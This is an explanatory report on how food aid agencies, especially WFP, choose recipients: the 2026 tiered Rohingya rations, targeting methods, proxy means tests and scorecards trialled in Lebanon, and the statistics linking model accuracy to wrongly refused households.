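# Human Review of Algorithmic Eligibility Decisions in Food Aid, and What Household Data Miss

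## How food aid agencies decide who receives help

Food aid agencies give food, or cash and vouchers to buy it, to people who cannot otherwise get enough to eat. They seldom have enough for everyone who qualifies, so each programme needs a procedure for deciding which households receive help and how much. In the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, until March 2026, the procedure was about as simple as it can be: the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, gave every person the same $12 a month. On 1 April 2026 it replaced the equal ration with three tiers. Households that WFP assesses as "extremely food insecure" still get $12 per person, "highly food insecure" households get $10, and households that are merely "food insecure" get $7. (On Bhasan Char, an island where goods cost more, each amount is a dollar higher.)

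The camps hold nearly 1.2 million people, most of whom fled attacks by Myanmar's military in 2017. They may not legally work in Bangladesh, and no other agency gives them monthly food aid. WFP used a survey in 2025 to assign households to the tiers. The top tier has 33 percent of households, the middle one 50 percent and the lowest 17 percent, according to figures Arab News reported from Mohammed Mizanur Rahman, the Bangladeshi official in charge of the camps. WFP says the top tier includes families headed by children, those headed by women or older people with no able-bodied adult man, and those with a disabled member. Nobody lost food aid altogether, but two-thirds of households now get less than before. If households are of similar size across the tiers, the average ration has fallen by 15 percent, from $12 to about $10.15. These averages exclude a $3 monthly voucher for fresh food, for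 which the most vulnerable households also qualify.

Whether money drove the change is in dispute. WFP's announcement describes the new system as "not driven by funding considerations", but Mohammed Jashim, a refugee with three children, told Arab News that rations "keep shrinking because of the global funding crunch". WFP spokesperson Kun Li also objected to the phrase "ration cut". Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026) explains that WFP uses that term only for rations below 2,100 calories a day, and calculates that even households on the $7 ration can still reach that level. Rahman disagreed, saying that a ration cut is exactly what the refugees are getting.

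The planning documents support the refugees' reading. The 2026 joint response plan, published by Humanitarian Action, lists vulnerability-based prioritization of food aid as already planned "due to funding constraints". WFP's worldwide funding had fallen by about 40 percent in 2025, according to Myanmar Now's *Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh worry ahead of food aid cuts*, and in March of that year the agency announced a cut to $6 that it never carried out. WFP may well have measured real differences between households, but it probably would not have acted on them in this way with a full budget.

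Refugees also object to the sorting itself. In Rohingya Khobor's *Crisis in the Rohingya Camps*, they argue that nearly all families are in the same position, since even a household with a healthy adult man has no stable income where the law forbids him to work. This challenges the reasoning behind the tiers, which treat the lack of such a man as a sign of need. According to the response plan, 65 percent of refugee households reported some income in 2025, so families do differ, but the earnings were low and irregular.

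In its May country brief, WFP (2026) acknowledged that fewer people collected their rations in early April because of dissatisfaction with the tiers, and reported that full coverage had returned by mid-month. The effects inside households take longer to appear. Zonaid (2026), in *Rohingya Camps*, described Mohammed Dullah's family of nine, whose monthly aid fell from $12 to $7 each, a total loss of $45 a month. Dullah's 15-year-old son has left school for a market job that pays about $49. A new survey would record a working member in that household, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the family needs less.

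### Targeting, prioritization and the methods in use

WFP calls its Bangladesh scheme the Targeting and Prioritization Exercise. Targeting means selecting the areas, households or people who should receive assistance. Prioritization means choosing whom to assist among people already found to be in need, when money is short. WFP's definition of prioritization also includes reducing people's entitlements for lack of resources. An agency that looks for the hungry households in a district and passes over the well-fed ones is targeting. If it finds 1,000 hungry households and has food for 400, it must prioritize, and a refusal then means only that other families ranked higher. The Bangladesh tiers do not fit these definitions well. WFP found every Rohingya household food insecure, so it had no well-fed households to pass over. That leaves prioritization, which presupposes a shortage of money,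 but WFP says such a shortage was not the reason for the tiers.

Agencies select people in six main ways, for either purpose.

| Method | How it selects | A strength | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Everyone in an area receives aid | Leaves out almost nobody | Spends scarce money on households that could manage without it |
| Status-based | Everyone with a certain status, such as refugee, receives aid | Quick to start | Ignores differences in need within the group |
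| Categorical | Households with listed traits qualify, such as a disabled member or a woman as head | Staff can check most of the traits easily | The traits can be too generic to show who is hungry |
| Community-based | Local people or committees say who is most in need | People accept the result more readily | Local elites can steer the list |
| Data-driven | A formula or scorecard ranks households from survey answers | The agency can re-rank households when its budget changes | Needs a costly survey, which goes out of date |
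| Hybrid | Combines data with the judgement of the community | Each source can make up for gaps in the other | Takes the time and staff of both |

These methods overlap in practice. The old Rohingya ration was both blanket and status-based, because everyone in the camps was a refugee. Categorical selection becomes categorical scoring when an agency gives points for each trait and ranks households by the total. Any ranking also needs a cutoff, the score or rank that separates households that receive aid from those that do not.

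Most of the judgements in the table come from a strategic evaluation of WFP's practice. The strength listed for categorical selection and the weakness listed for hybrids follow instead from how those methods work. WFP commissioned the evaluation from an outside research institute, the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), and presented a summary to its Executive Board in February (WFP 2026). The evaluation covers January 2019 to May 2025, with case studies in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jordan, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and South Sudan, and remote studies of the Dominican Republic and Haiti. The evaluators held 301 interviews with people who knew the programmes and surveyed 91 WFP employees from 52 country offices. GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* reports that they also consulted 423 members of affected communities.

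The evaluators found that community-based selection is still the most common method for food and cash that WFP gives without conditions, followed by categorical, status-based and mixed methods. Offices sometimes use blanket distribution, and data-driven and hybrid selection are growing. WFP has used vulnerability scorecards in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in Haiti it combined a social registry with checks by the community. In Jordan it worked with the UN refugee agency and the World Bank on a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's spending or food security from traits that are easier to observe. WFP often builds a score where a census exists and staff can survey households, but it usually turns to the community where data are few or fighting blocks access. Offices rarely record why they chose a particular method.

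The evaluators judged these choices largely appropriate, but their judgment deserves some caution because WFP does not systematically collect data on how many needy households its methods miss. Jordan was the only one of the seven countries where WFP compared the food security of people it assisted with that of people it did not. In Haiti, it asked people for their opinion on whether the right households had been chosen. The evaluators therefore relied mainly on documents and on what staff and communities told them.

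The evaluators found that how an office carries out a method often matters more than which method it picks. They traced errors to outdated or incomplete household data, and to partner organisations that ran the selection with little support or oversight. Some community consultations had no safeguard against local elites taking control, and women sometimes had no real influence on who was selected. Offices also sometimes applied categories such as "headed by a woman" without checking them against local information on who was short of food.

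### Why selection has become harsher

The number of acutely hungry people in the countries where WFP works rose from 135 million in 2019 to more than 319 million in 2025. Donors gave more each year until 2022, but not enough to keep pace, and in 2025 total humanitarian funding halved. By October 2025 WFP was 66 percent short of the funding its country plans required. The shortfall against full need was larger, because WFP had already told its offices to base their plans on the money they could realistically expect.

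Many offices sharply reduced the number of people they reached. Some also cut rations for people in the two worst phases of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the five-phase scale agencies use to grade hunger. In some countries WFP adopted what the evaluators call "hyper-prioritization", assisting only the people it identifies as the most vulnerable of all those short of food, so a household can meet all the usual criteria for need and still receive no aid.

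In earlier years, WFP tended to spread shortages across recipients by giving smaller rations or helping for shorter periods. More than 90 percent of the food it gave without conditions in 2023 fell short of nutritional needs, as did 80 percent of such rations in 2024. Under its strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, WFP aims to reach fewer people with better assistance. In its guidance, it warns offices against letting a ration fall below 70 percent of daily requirements, after allowing for what households can provide for themselves. There is a good case for this approach, since a ration that is too small may do little for anyone. But it also makes selection mistakes more harmful, because a family that the agency misjudges can lose a full ration instead of part of a thin one.

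The pressure has continued since the evaluation. WFP (2025) expected to aid roughly one-third of those in need in 2026, and warned that it might receive only about half of the $13 billion needed. It plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, compared with 103 million in 2026, according to allAfrica's *4 Things to Know About WFP's 2027 Global Outlook* (2026). WFP now cites 266 million acutely hungry people, but that figure comes from a different count, the Global Report on Food Crises, so it does not show a fall from 319 million. Matthew Hollingworth, a WFP assistant executive director, said that "we're leaving people behind" and that the gap will probably grow, in Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026).

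More precise selection also costs money, and the same cuts are reducing the number of staff who know how to do it. The evaluators reported that WFP would abolish several targeting advisers' posts at headquarters in 2026 and phase out the targeting hub it shares with the UN refugee agency. Once an office has decided how many people it will help and signed contracts with its partners, it also has little or no reserve for adding households whose appeals are valid.

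### Two kinds of error

Exclusion error is the share of households in need that the method leaves out. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not in need by the chosen definition.

In a hypothetical village of ten households, five are in need, and an agency has food for four. The agency selects four households, three of which are in need. Two of the five needy households go without, so the exclusion error is 2/5, or 40 percent. One of the four selected households did not need the food, so the inclusion error is 1/4, or 25 percent. The two figures are easy to misread side by side because they have different denominators.

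Part of the 40 percent exclusion error comes from a shortage of food rather than poor selection. With food for four households and five in need, even a perfect ranking leaves out one of the five, an exclusion error of 20 percent. A reviewer who spots the household that did not need help, and gives its place to one that does, can therefore reduce the error from 40 percent to 20, but reducing it further would require a fifth ration. Blanket distribution to all ten households would eliminate the exclusion error but raise the inclusion error to 50 percent, at two and a half times the cost.

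Both errors also depend on where the agency draws the line of need. If it narrows the definition until only the three needy households it reached still count, the exclusion error drops to zero even though nobody has eaten more. Agencies that hyper-prioritize can therefore look more accurate simply because they count fewer households as needy. In the Rohingya camps, the standard measures capture almost no mistakes because every household counts as food insecure and receives something. A family that WFP places in the wrong tier appears in neither error, although it may be losing $5 per person each month.

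### Scores for households and forecasts for areas

A household score is calculated from one family's survey answers and determines that family's place in the ranking. WFP also uses artificial intelligence for a separate task, forecasting hunger across whole areas. Its public platform HungerMap Live, launched in 2020, monitors more than 90 countries using data on climate, prices, farming and other conditions. A new version in April 2026 added features for predicting where hunger will get worse.

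allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) gives an example. WFP staff used the platform to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu. The agency then gave food aid to 48,000 people there, and treated or protected another group, 3,000 women and children, with nutrition support. The forecasts helped them choose the district. HungerMap Live decides no household's eligibility, and WFP's team in Somalia still needs assessments on the ground.

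Targeting by area can still exclude hungry families. WFP commonly starts with areas in IPC phase 3 or worse, and the evaluators warned that this can cause significant exclusion errors, because a single phase for a whole area hides differences between the people in it. A hungry family in a phase 1 or 2 district may never be surveyed, which leaves staff with no score to review and the family with no refusal to appeal.

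## From household survey to eligibility list

Where an agency does survey families, it may use a formula to decide which of them to help. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how such formulas were built for WFP's food parcels in Lebanon and reports a trial of the lists they produced. The parcels went to Lebanese citizens, not refugees. WFP began handing them out in 2020, during the country's economic collapse, and by 2023 it was reaching 73,520 households, about 5 percent of the population. Each month a household could collect one parcel of rice, pasta, lentils, oil and other staples for every two members, up to three parcels. A parcel was worth about $32, or 13 percent of what the median Lebanese household spends. After funding fell, WFP reviewed 58,501 of these households for January 2024 and planned to keep 25,160, or 43 percent.

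It could have asked all 58,501 how much they spend and what they eat. But a full spending interview takes between an hour and a half and three hours, and people may misremember the answers, or distort them if aid depends on what they say. A proxy means test avoids most of this. Interviewers ask a few thousand households the long questions and everybody the short ones. The long survey shows how traits such as family size, schooling and owning a car relate to spending, and the formula uses those traits to estimate spending for the remaining households.

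### Choosing what to predict

Someone first has to define need in a way that a survey can measure. Baliki and colleagues worked with WFP's Lebanon office on three proxy means tests, each using a different definition of need.

The first predicts spending per person. Interviewers asked about food over the past seven days, regular bills over the past 30 days and rarer costs, such as schooling, over the past six months, and the team converted everything to a monthly figure. It then divided that figure by household size, counting the first adult as 1, anyone else aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. A couple with two small children count as 2.1 people, so if they spend $210 a month, their spending counts as $100 per person, rather than the $52.50 they would get by dividing by four.

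The second predicts the Food Consumption Score (FCS), which rates a household from 0 to 112 by how often it ate each food group in the past seven days, weighted by nutritional value. Each day with meat or fish adds 4 points, dairy 4, pulses 3, staples 2, vegetables 1, fruit 1, sugar 0.5 and oil 0.5. A family that ate bread, oil and sugar every day, vegetables on four days, lentils on three and yogurt once would score 14 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 38. In Lebanon, WFP regards a score above 42 as acceptable and one below 28 as poor, so this family is borderline.

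WFP's Consolidated Approach for Reporting Indicators of Food Insecurity (CARI) combines the FCS with spending and signs of distress, such as taking children out of school. It sorts households into four classes, and the third test predicts whether a household belongs in the worst two.

Although the FCS looks like the natural choice for a food programme, it covers only one week, and a family can have a good or bad week for reasons that have little to do with its lasting traits. Spending is steadier and easier to predict, but it measures poverty, and the poorest families are not always the ones eating worst.

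### The survey behind the formula

The training data came from the Lebanon Household Survey, which measured both the traits and the outcome. WFP, the World Bank and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) ran the survey between January and May 2023 and interviewed 3,597 households. These included well-off families who would never have received a parcel, so the team dropped the quarter with the highest spending, after comparing the errors that resulted from trimming between 1 and 50 percent. This left at most about 2,700 households.

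Because of poor security, the survey had no in-person interviews in the governorates of Baalbek-Hermel, Nabatieh and South Lebanon. According to the evaluation's district counts, 7,249 of the 25,160 households that WFP kept (29 percent) lived there. The formulas therefore ranked a large part of the caseload using relationships estimated from interviews elsewhere in the country. This may have done little harm, but the training data cannot show whether it did.

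The agency can use a trait only if it also has that information for every applicant. WFP took a census of all 58,501 households in August and September 2023, and 126 of its variables matched ones in the training survey. The team split categories into yes/no variables and added squares and combinations of traits, which gave 293 possible predictors. Information outside the 126 variables could not affect a household's score, even if it mattered a great deal to that family.

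### Fitting the formula

The spending model has a standard form. Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, set it out for an earlier model of Syrian refugees in Lebanon:

log(yᵢ) = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + eᵢ

Here i stands for a household, yᵢ is its monthly spending per person, and log is the natural logarithm. The x terms are its k traits, for example xᵢ₁ = 1 if it owns a car and 0 if not. β₀ is a starting value that all households share, and each of the other βs is the weight on one trait. The last term, eᵢ, is the part of the household's spending that the traits do not account for. The effect of a week of casual work or an unexpected hospital bill is included in eᵢ unless some trait tracks it. For a new applicant, the agency can calculate everything in the formula except eᵢ.

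Because the formula predicts a logarithm, the weights work roughly as percentages. In an invented example, β₀ is 4.6, the weight on a car is 0.20 and the weight on each child is −0.12. A household with three children and no car gets 4.6 − 0.36 = 4.24, which corresponds to about $69 per person. The same household with a car gets 4.44, or about $85 per person.

An ordinary regression with 293 traits and fewer than 2,700 households will pick up many patterns that exist in the sample by chance. It then fits the surveyed families very well and new ones badly. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) limits this problem. It looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

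Σᵢ (log(yᵢ) − β₀ − β₁xᵢ₁ − … − βₖxᵢₖ)², subject to |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ| ≤ λ

The bracket is the prediction error for one household, and Σᵢ adds up the squared errors of all surveyed households. The vertical bars mean the size of a weight, ignoring its sign. λ caps the total size of the weights, excluding β₀. Under a tight cap, many weights become exactly zero and their traits drop out of the formula.

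The cap comes from testing. Altındağ and colleagues divided their sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and checked its predictions on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They then chose the model with the fewest traits among those whose error was close to the lowest. Baliki and colleagues also compared models by their errors on households left out of the fitting. Their LASSO model for spending kept 93 of the 293 predictors.

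They also tried stepwise regression, which adds traits one at a time while the fit improves, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table gives the share of the variation between households that each model explained, measured on households not used to fit it. For spending and the FCS, this share is the R², which runs from 0 to 1. For CARI, a yes/no outcome, it is a similar measure called D².

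| Outcome | Stepwise regression | LASSO | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| FCS | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| CARI (food insecure or not) | 0.22 | 0.24 | not given |

The spending model has an R² of 0.56, so its predictions for individual households are imprecise. Its typical error is about 0.46 on the log scale, or a factor of nearly 1.6. A household with predicted spending of $70 per person could easily be spending $44 or $111.

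The FCS results are worse and less clear. Baliki and colleagues write that LASSO was the most accurate method for every outcome, and WFP used it for all three tests, but it has the lowest R² of the three methods for the FCS. The stepwise squared errors appear to have been reported as square roots, and once they are squared, LASSO has the smallest FCS error. The two rankings cannot both be right for the same set of test households. One possible explanation is that the squared errors describe the households used for fitting, in which case they are a poor guide to accuracy for new households. Whichever ranking is correct, the typical error is around 17 points, more than the 14 points that separate a poor diet from an acceptable one.

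The 58,501 households behind all these figures had also already been through at least one selection, so they probably resembled each other more than households in the general population do. Altındağ and colleagues point out that proxy means tests wrongly exclude more people when households are more alike.

### From scores to a list

The team then applied the weights to each household's census answers, ranked the households from most to least needy by predicted outcome, and kept the top 43 percent. Because the cutoff is a rank, a household's result depends on the other households in the pool. A household that would make the list in a well-off caseload could miss it in a poorer one.

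WFP based the 43 percent on the minimum expenditure basket (MEB), the estimated monthly cost of meeting a household's basic needs, which it put at $71 per person. It used the training survey to estimate the share of households that consumed less than this. That share also depends on how the sample was trimmed. If 43 percent of the poorer three-quarters were below the basket, the share in the whole survey was only about 32 percent, and trimming half the sample would have raised it to nearly two-thirds. WFP could check its figure against a July 2023 monitoring survey of 1,000 recipient households, in which 44 percent were below the basket. That makes the cutoff a reasonable estimate of how many households were in need, though it is based on spending and WFP applied it unchanged to the FCS and CARI lists.

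The share of households kept on the lists varied widely by region. Across all the methods in the trial, 78 percent of the households in Akkar, in the far north, kept their parcels, compared with 21 percent in Keserwane, on the coast north of Beirut. WFP still selects households this way in Lebanon. On its *Overall Information* page, it tells Lebanese families that a statistical model of socio-economic factors determined who would get food aid in 2026.

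### A scorecard from expert opinion

The fourth method in the trial was categorical scoring, which requires no training survey. Twenty-eight people with experience of food aid in Lebanon, most of them from non-governmental organisations, looked at 55 yes/no traits in November 2023. Of these, 33 were possible reasons to include a household and 22 to exclude one. Each expert ranked up to ten. A trait earned 10 points for each first place, 9 for each second place, and so on down to 1, and the team added up the points.

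Consider an invented couple in their forties. They have no income, one of them has diabetes, and they own a car and a washing machine. Leaving aside any other traits, the published weights give:

| Trait | Points |
|---|---|
| No income | +27 |
| Member with a chronic disease | +7.4 |
| Car | −27 |
| Washing machine | −14 |
| Total | −6.6 |

In this score the car cancels out having no income at all. If the couple sold it, their total would jump to 20.4.

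The two traits have equal weights because the team rescaled the experts' points. The experts gave far more points to reasons for including people than to reasons for excluding them, and the team shrank the inclusion points so that both lists ran from 0 to 27. The published weights suggest that the team divided by five. Every inclusion weight is a multiple of 0.2, and multiplying these weights by five and adding the exclusion points gives 1,454, just under the 1,540 that 28 experts could award. If the team did divide by five, "no income" originally had 135 points and a car had 27. The couple's total would have been +131, and their low score comes from the rescaling.

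Overlapping traits cause a different problem, because the formula can count the same hardship several times. A widow of 70 who lives alone on money from a son abroad and owns the same car and washing machine would get 15 points as a woman heading a household, 23.4 as a widow, 15 as an elderly head, 6.6 because the household has an elderly member and 15.2 because nobody in it is of working age. Her total would be 34.2, far above the couple with no income. A physical disability of the household head counts under four headings, for 47.4 points, while a chronic disease earns 7.4. A regression handles this better, since it estimates each weight with the other traits already in the formula. The experts ranked the traits they thought important, and nobody asked them how much a second or third sign of the same problem should add.

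### How the four lists compared

WFP divided the 58,501 households at random into four equal groups and used a different method in each, keeping about 6,290 households per group. Baliki and colleagues also worked out whether each household would have been kept under the other three methods. All four methods would have kept 7,727 households (13 percent) and dropped 15,295 (26 percent). For the remaining 61 percent, the outcome depended on the method. *Re-targeting Humanitarian Assistance*, the trial's public registration (Baliki, Dunsch and Guariso, 2025), calls these households "marginal".

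Even the three proxy means tests often selected different households. The average correlation between their selections was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical lists and 0 no more agreement than chance. The next table, calculated from the evaluation's household counts, shows the percentage of households selected by one method that another method also selected. Two lists drawn at random would share 43 percent of their households.

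| | Spending test | FCS test | CARI test | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending test | – | 66 | 80 | 44 |
| FCS test | 66 | – | 76 | 53 |
| CARI test | 80 | 76 | – | 50 |
| Scorecard | 44 | 53 | 50 | – |

The spending test and the scorecard agreed barely more often than two random selections would. The scorecard selected 8,219 households, about a third of its total, that none of the statistical tests would have kept.

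The scorecard and the three tests also selected different kinds of household. Women headed 53 percent of the households selected by the scorecard, but 25 to 32 percent of those selected by the tests. Unemployed people headed 61 percent of the scorecard households and 28 to 36 percent of the test households. Compared with the spending test, the scorecard selected households with 1.5 fewer members and heads about ten years older. The scorecard households were also 5 percentage points more likely to own a car, despite the 27-point penalty for owning one, presumably because points for age and widowhood outweighed it.

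Interviewers visited about 6,400 households in May and June 2024 and again in early 2025. Although the lists differed, Baliki and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups in average FCS, food spending or mental well-being in either round. The averages included both the households that kept their parcels and those that lost them. The scorecard group did slightly worse on an index of coping behaviour such as skipping meals (16.0 against 14.9 for the spending test, on a scale of 0 to 56), but only in the second round, and the evidence was weak. With so many comparisons, one or two results like that can be expected by chance.

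The four methods may still differ in how well they find people in need. Every group received the same number of parcels, and losing them lowered a household's FCS by only about 1.5 points after six months. Suppose the parcels raised FCS by twice that much for every household that only the spending test would pick, and not at all for those that only the scorecard would pick. Each of these sets is about 24 percent of the caseload, so the group averages would differ by roughly 0.7 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with some 1,600 interviewed households per group. The comparison was even weaker by the second round, because WFP had given emergency cash to 74 percent of the dropped households after the war with Israel escalated in autumn 2024.

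Baliki and colleagues therefore also looked at who was kept and who was dropped, and conclude that the scorecard did worse here. Of the households it excluded, 38 percent had below-median wealth, compared with 30 percent for the proxy means tests, and the households it excluded appealed more often. The wealth comparison somewhat favors the tests, because they predict need from many of the same household assets that make up most of the wealth index. The coping index is better evidence. In the first round, the households that the spending test had kept scored 4.1 points worse than those it had dropped, even though the kept households were still receiving food. Under the scorecard, the kept households were slightly better off than the dropped ones. This suggests that the spending test found more families in difficulty, although the evaluators acknowledge that the scorecard may instead have picked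 families whom the parcels helped more.

They also cite food spending in support, but those figures favour the scorecard. Under the scorecard, kept households spent about $55 a month less on food than dropped ones, while under the spending test the gap was about $4. Much of this difference is probably because the scorecard tends to select small families and the figures are for whole households. The FCS does not separate the two methods. Overall the evidence favours the proxy means tests, but by less than the evaluation's summary suggests.

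In *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, WFP's web summary of the evaluation, Dunsch also reports that combining methods selects more vulnerable households. But WFP did not combine methods for any group in the trial. The claim rests mainly on evidence that households chosen by several methods were poorer, less educated and more likely to appeal if dropped. The claim is plausible, and WFP has already piloted the approach in new programmes in Lebanon, but nobody has yet shown that using a combined list leaves people better fed.

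### Using records the agency already has

Visiting every applicant is expensive. Altındağ and colleagues avoided this by building a model whose predictors all came from administrative databases that agencies already held. They designed it to direct more than $380 million a year in cash and other aid, including money for food, to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. They still needed a sample survey to measure spending, and used one of 4,364 households from spring 2018. The predictors came chiefly from UNHCR's registration records, which cover age, sex, schooling, past occupation, place of origin, disability and medical conditions, but not possessions or housing quality.

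A family that already receives cash aid spends more because of it, so a naive formula would rate the family as able to manage without aid. To correct for this, Altındağ and colleagues included current aid among the possible predictors when they fitted the model, then set its weight to zero when they scored people for the next round.

Households counted as severely vulnerable if they spent less than $87 per person a month. The registration model missed 26.7 percent of the households below that line (the exclusion error), and its inclusion error was 30.9 percent. A model with survey questions on housing and possessions did a little better, at 24.3 and 28.6 percent, but had no advantage for the very poorest. In a programme covering half the population, either model would have selected about three-quarters of the poorest tenth. Most of the gain came from one question, about the type of housing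 a family lived in. Adding that question to the registration form would have made the two models about equally accurate.

The survey model's results came from a simulation that assumed interviewers reach every household, which they seldom do in real surveys. The records model also passed a stricter test. After the team finished it, UNHCR and WFP interviewed 521 households whose data had not been used to fit it, and both error rates were between 29 and 30 percent, slightly lower than the cross-validated estimates for the same districts.

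Surveying about 200,000 refugee households at $25 a visit would have cost about $5 million. Altındağ and colleagues calculate that this money could instead support more than 2,300 additional families for a year, roughly the number that the less accurate model would wrongly exclude. The two approaches are therefore about equal on cost, but the survey would also have required finding 200,000 families, which is difficult in practice.

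Scoring from files also means no one from the agency sees the household. Field staff were sceptical of this, and Altındağ and colleagues report that the check on 521 households helped partly because staff could visit families and compare the predictions with what they found. UNHCR's files also lacked education data for 12 percent of the refugees, and the model treats "unknown" as a separate category so that every household still gets a score.

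## How often the scores misjudge households

The number of households that a formula puts on the wrong side of the cutoff depends largely on its R², the share of the variation between households that it accounts for. With some simplifying assumptions, analysts can estimate the number of wrong refusals from R², but an R² of 0.56 does not mean that the formula is right 56 percent of the time.

### From R² to wrong refusals

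Take 1,000 households, of which the 500 with the lowest true welfare are in need. An agency has enough money for 500 and picks the 500 with the lowest predicted welfare. Assume that true and predicted welfare are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms a plain oval cloud. The correlation between them, ρ, is the square root of R² when the formula is a well-fitted regression. For two variables of this kind, the chance that a household is in the lower half on both is:

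P(in need and served) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Half of all households are in need, so doubling this gives the share of needy households that the agency serves. The rest are the exclusion error:

Exclusion error = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of needy households that miss out falls from half in a lottery, where ρ is 0, to zero with perfect prediction, where ρ is 1 and its arcsine is π/2. For the Lebanese spending model, ρ = √0.56 = 0.748 and its arcsine is 0.846, so the share is 0.5 − 0.846/π = 0.231, or about 115 of the 500 needy households.

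| Selection by | R² | ρ | Needy households missed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| A formula as weak as Lebanon's FCS model | 0.13 | 0.36 | 191 |
| A formula as good as Lebanon's spending model | 0.56 | 0.75 | 115 |
| A hypothetical, far better formula | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51 |

Because the agency serves exactly as many households as are in need, it wrongly accepts one household for each one it wrongly refuses, so the inclusion error equals the exclusion error. The table also shows that the last errors are hard to eliminate. An R² of 0.5 is enough to halve the errors of a lottery, but missing only one needy household in ten requires an R² of about 0.9.

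The arithmetic assumes a bell curve, which spending on a log scale often roughly follows. The FCS is less likely to, since it cannot go below 0 or above 112. The results also depend on the shares of households in need and served. If 43 percent of households are in need and the agency serves 43 percent, as WFP planned in Lebanon, the stronger formula misses 26 percent of the needy, the weaker one 44 percent and a lottery 57 percent. The calculation also assumes that the survey measures welfare accurately. If families misreported their spending, some of the formula's apparent errors are errors in the survey. On the other hand, R² can easily be lower among the households the agency scores than among those it surveyed, in which case the formula makes more errors than calculated.

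Under the same assumptions, if a household's true welfare is z standard deviations from the average (negative for poorer households), its chance of refusal is Φ(ρz/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| True position among all households | Chance of refusal, R² = 0.56 | Chance of refusal, R² = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer than 95 percent | 3% | 26% |
| Poorer than 90 percent | 7% | 31% |
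| Poorer than 75 percent | 22% | 40% |
| Poorer than 55 percent | 44% | 48% |

With the stronger formula, most wrong refusals fall on households close to the line and the very poorest are fairly safe, so a reviewer could find many of the mistakes by concentrating on scores near the cutoff. With the weaker formula, even a household poorer than 95 percent of the others has about a one in four chance of being refused, so serious mistakes could be almost anywhere on the list.

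### Why predictions overstate the welfare of the poorest

Two families with the same recorded traits get the same score, even if one spends $50 per person a month and the other $150. The score is close to the average for families with those traits, because the regression is fitted to keep squared errors small. It is therefore too high for the poorer family and too low for the better-off one.

The weaker the traits are as predictors, the closer all the scores move to the overall average. If the formula is well fitted and the bell-curve assumptions hold, then for households at any given level of true welfare:

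Average prediction = overall average + R² × (true welfare − overall average)

Suppose the typical household spends $100 per person. A household that spends $50 is 0.69 below this on a log scale. If the formula has an R² of 0.56, its predictions for such households are only 0.39 below the typical level on average, which corresponds to about $68. With an R² of 0.13, the figure is about $91, so the formula barely distinguishes these households from typical ones. The formula with the higher R² underestimates spending for households that spend $200, predicting about $147 on average.

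No adjustment to the weights removes this problem. Stretching all predictions away from the average would make the numbers look more realistic, but it would leave the ranking the same and increase the typical error.

The pull towards the average does the most harm when an agency compares predictions with a fixed line. One of the model criteria in WFP's *Targeting and prioritization* (2021), its guidance for country offices, makes households ineligible if their predicted spending is above the minimum expenditure basket. If 25 percent of households are truly below such a line, a formula with an R² of 0.56 places only about 18 percent there, and one with an R² of 0.13 places 3 percent. An agency could then conclude that few people need help. WFP avoided this problem for Lebanese families by selecting a fixed share of them from the ranking, whatever the predicted amounts, but many of those selected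 can still be the wrong ones.

### Error rates in practice

Error rates in published tests of real formulas fall in the range expected from the arithmetic. The registration model for Syrian refugees, for example, missed between 27 and 30 percent of severely vulnerable households. In *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) tested models for general social assistance, not food aid, using national survey data from Indonesia. Standard machine-learning models missed 28 percent of poor households, defined as the poorest 40 percent. The error fell to 20 percent when the researchers grouped neighbouring districts, fitted a separate model to each group and added information about nearby areas, so data on location can evidently make up for some of what other household data miss.

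An exclusion error means little without knowing how many people the method selects. In an example from Malawi in WFP's guidance, WFP and UNHCR considered selecting refugees by categories already in the registration database. Choosing only households with a child aged 5 to 17 would have missed 30.7 percent of the highly vulnerable refugees. Adding six more categories, such as households headed by women and those with a disabled member, would have cut this to 16.9 percent, which appears much better than the Lebanese results.

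But the counts in the example suggest that the seven categories together covered about 29,400 of some 36,800 refugees, or 80 percent. Choosing the same number of refugees at random would have missed 20 percent of the highly vulnerable, only about three percentage points more than the categories missed. WFP also puts the inclusion error at 17 percent, but the counts give 21 percent under its own definition. WFP appears to have calculated the 17 percent as a share of all the refugees.

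The dispute over proxy means tests is partly about these numbers and partly about what to compare them with. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cite Brown and colleagues (2018) for the criticism that simple regressions can leave out a substantial portion of poor households. Critics also object that the formulas are secret. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) draws on 12 focus groups in Lebanon with 150 participants. Both Syrians and Lebanese in the groups described the selection as seemingly random or a matter of luck. De Soye and Saghir want rules that communities can understand and, in the longer run, benefits for everyone in a category, such as all disabled people.

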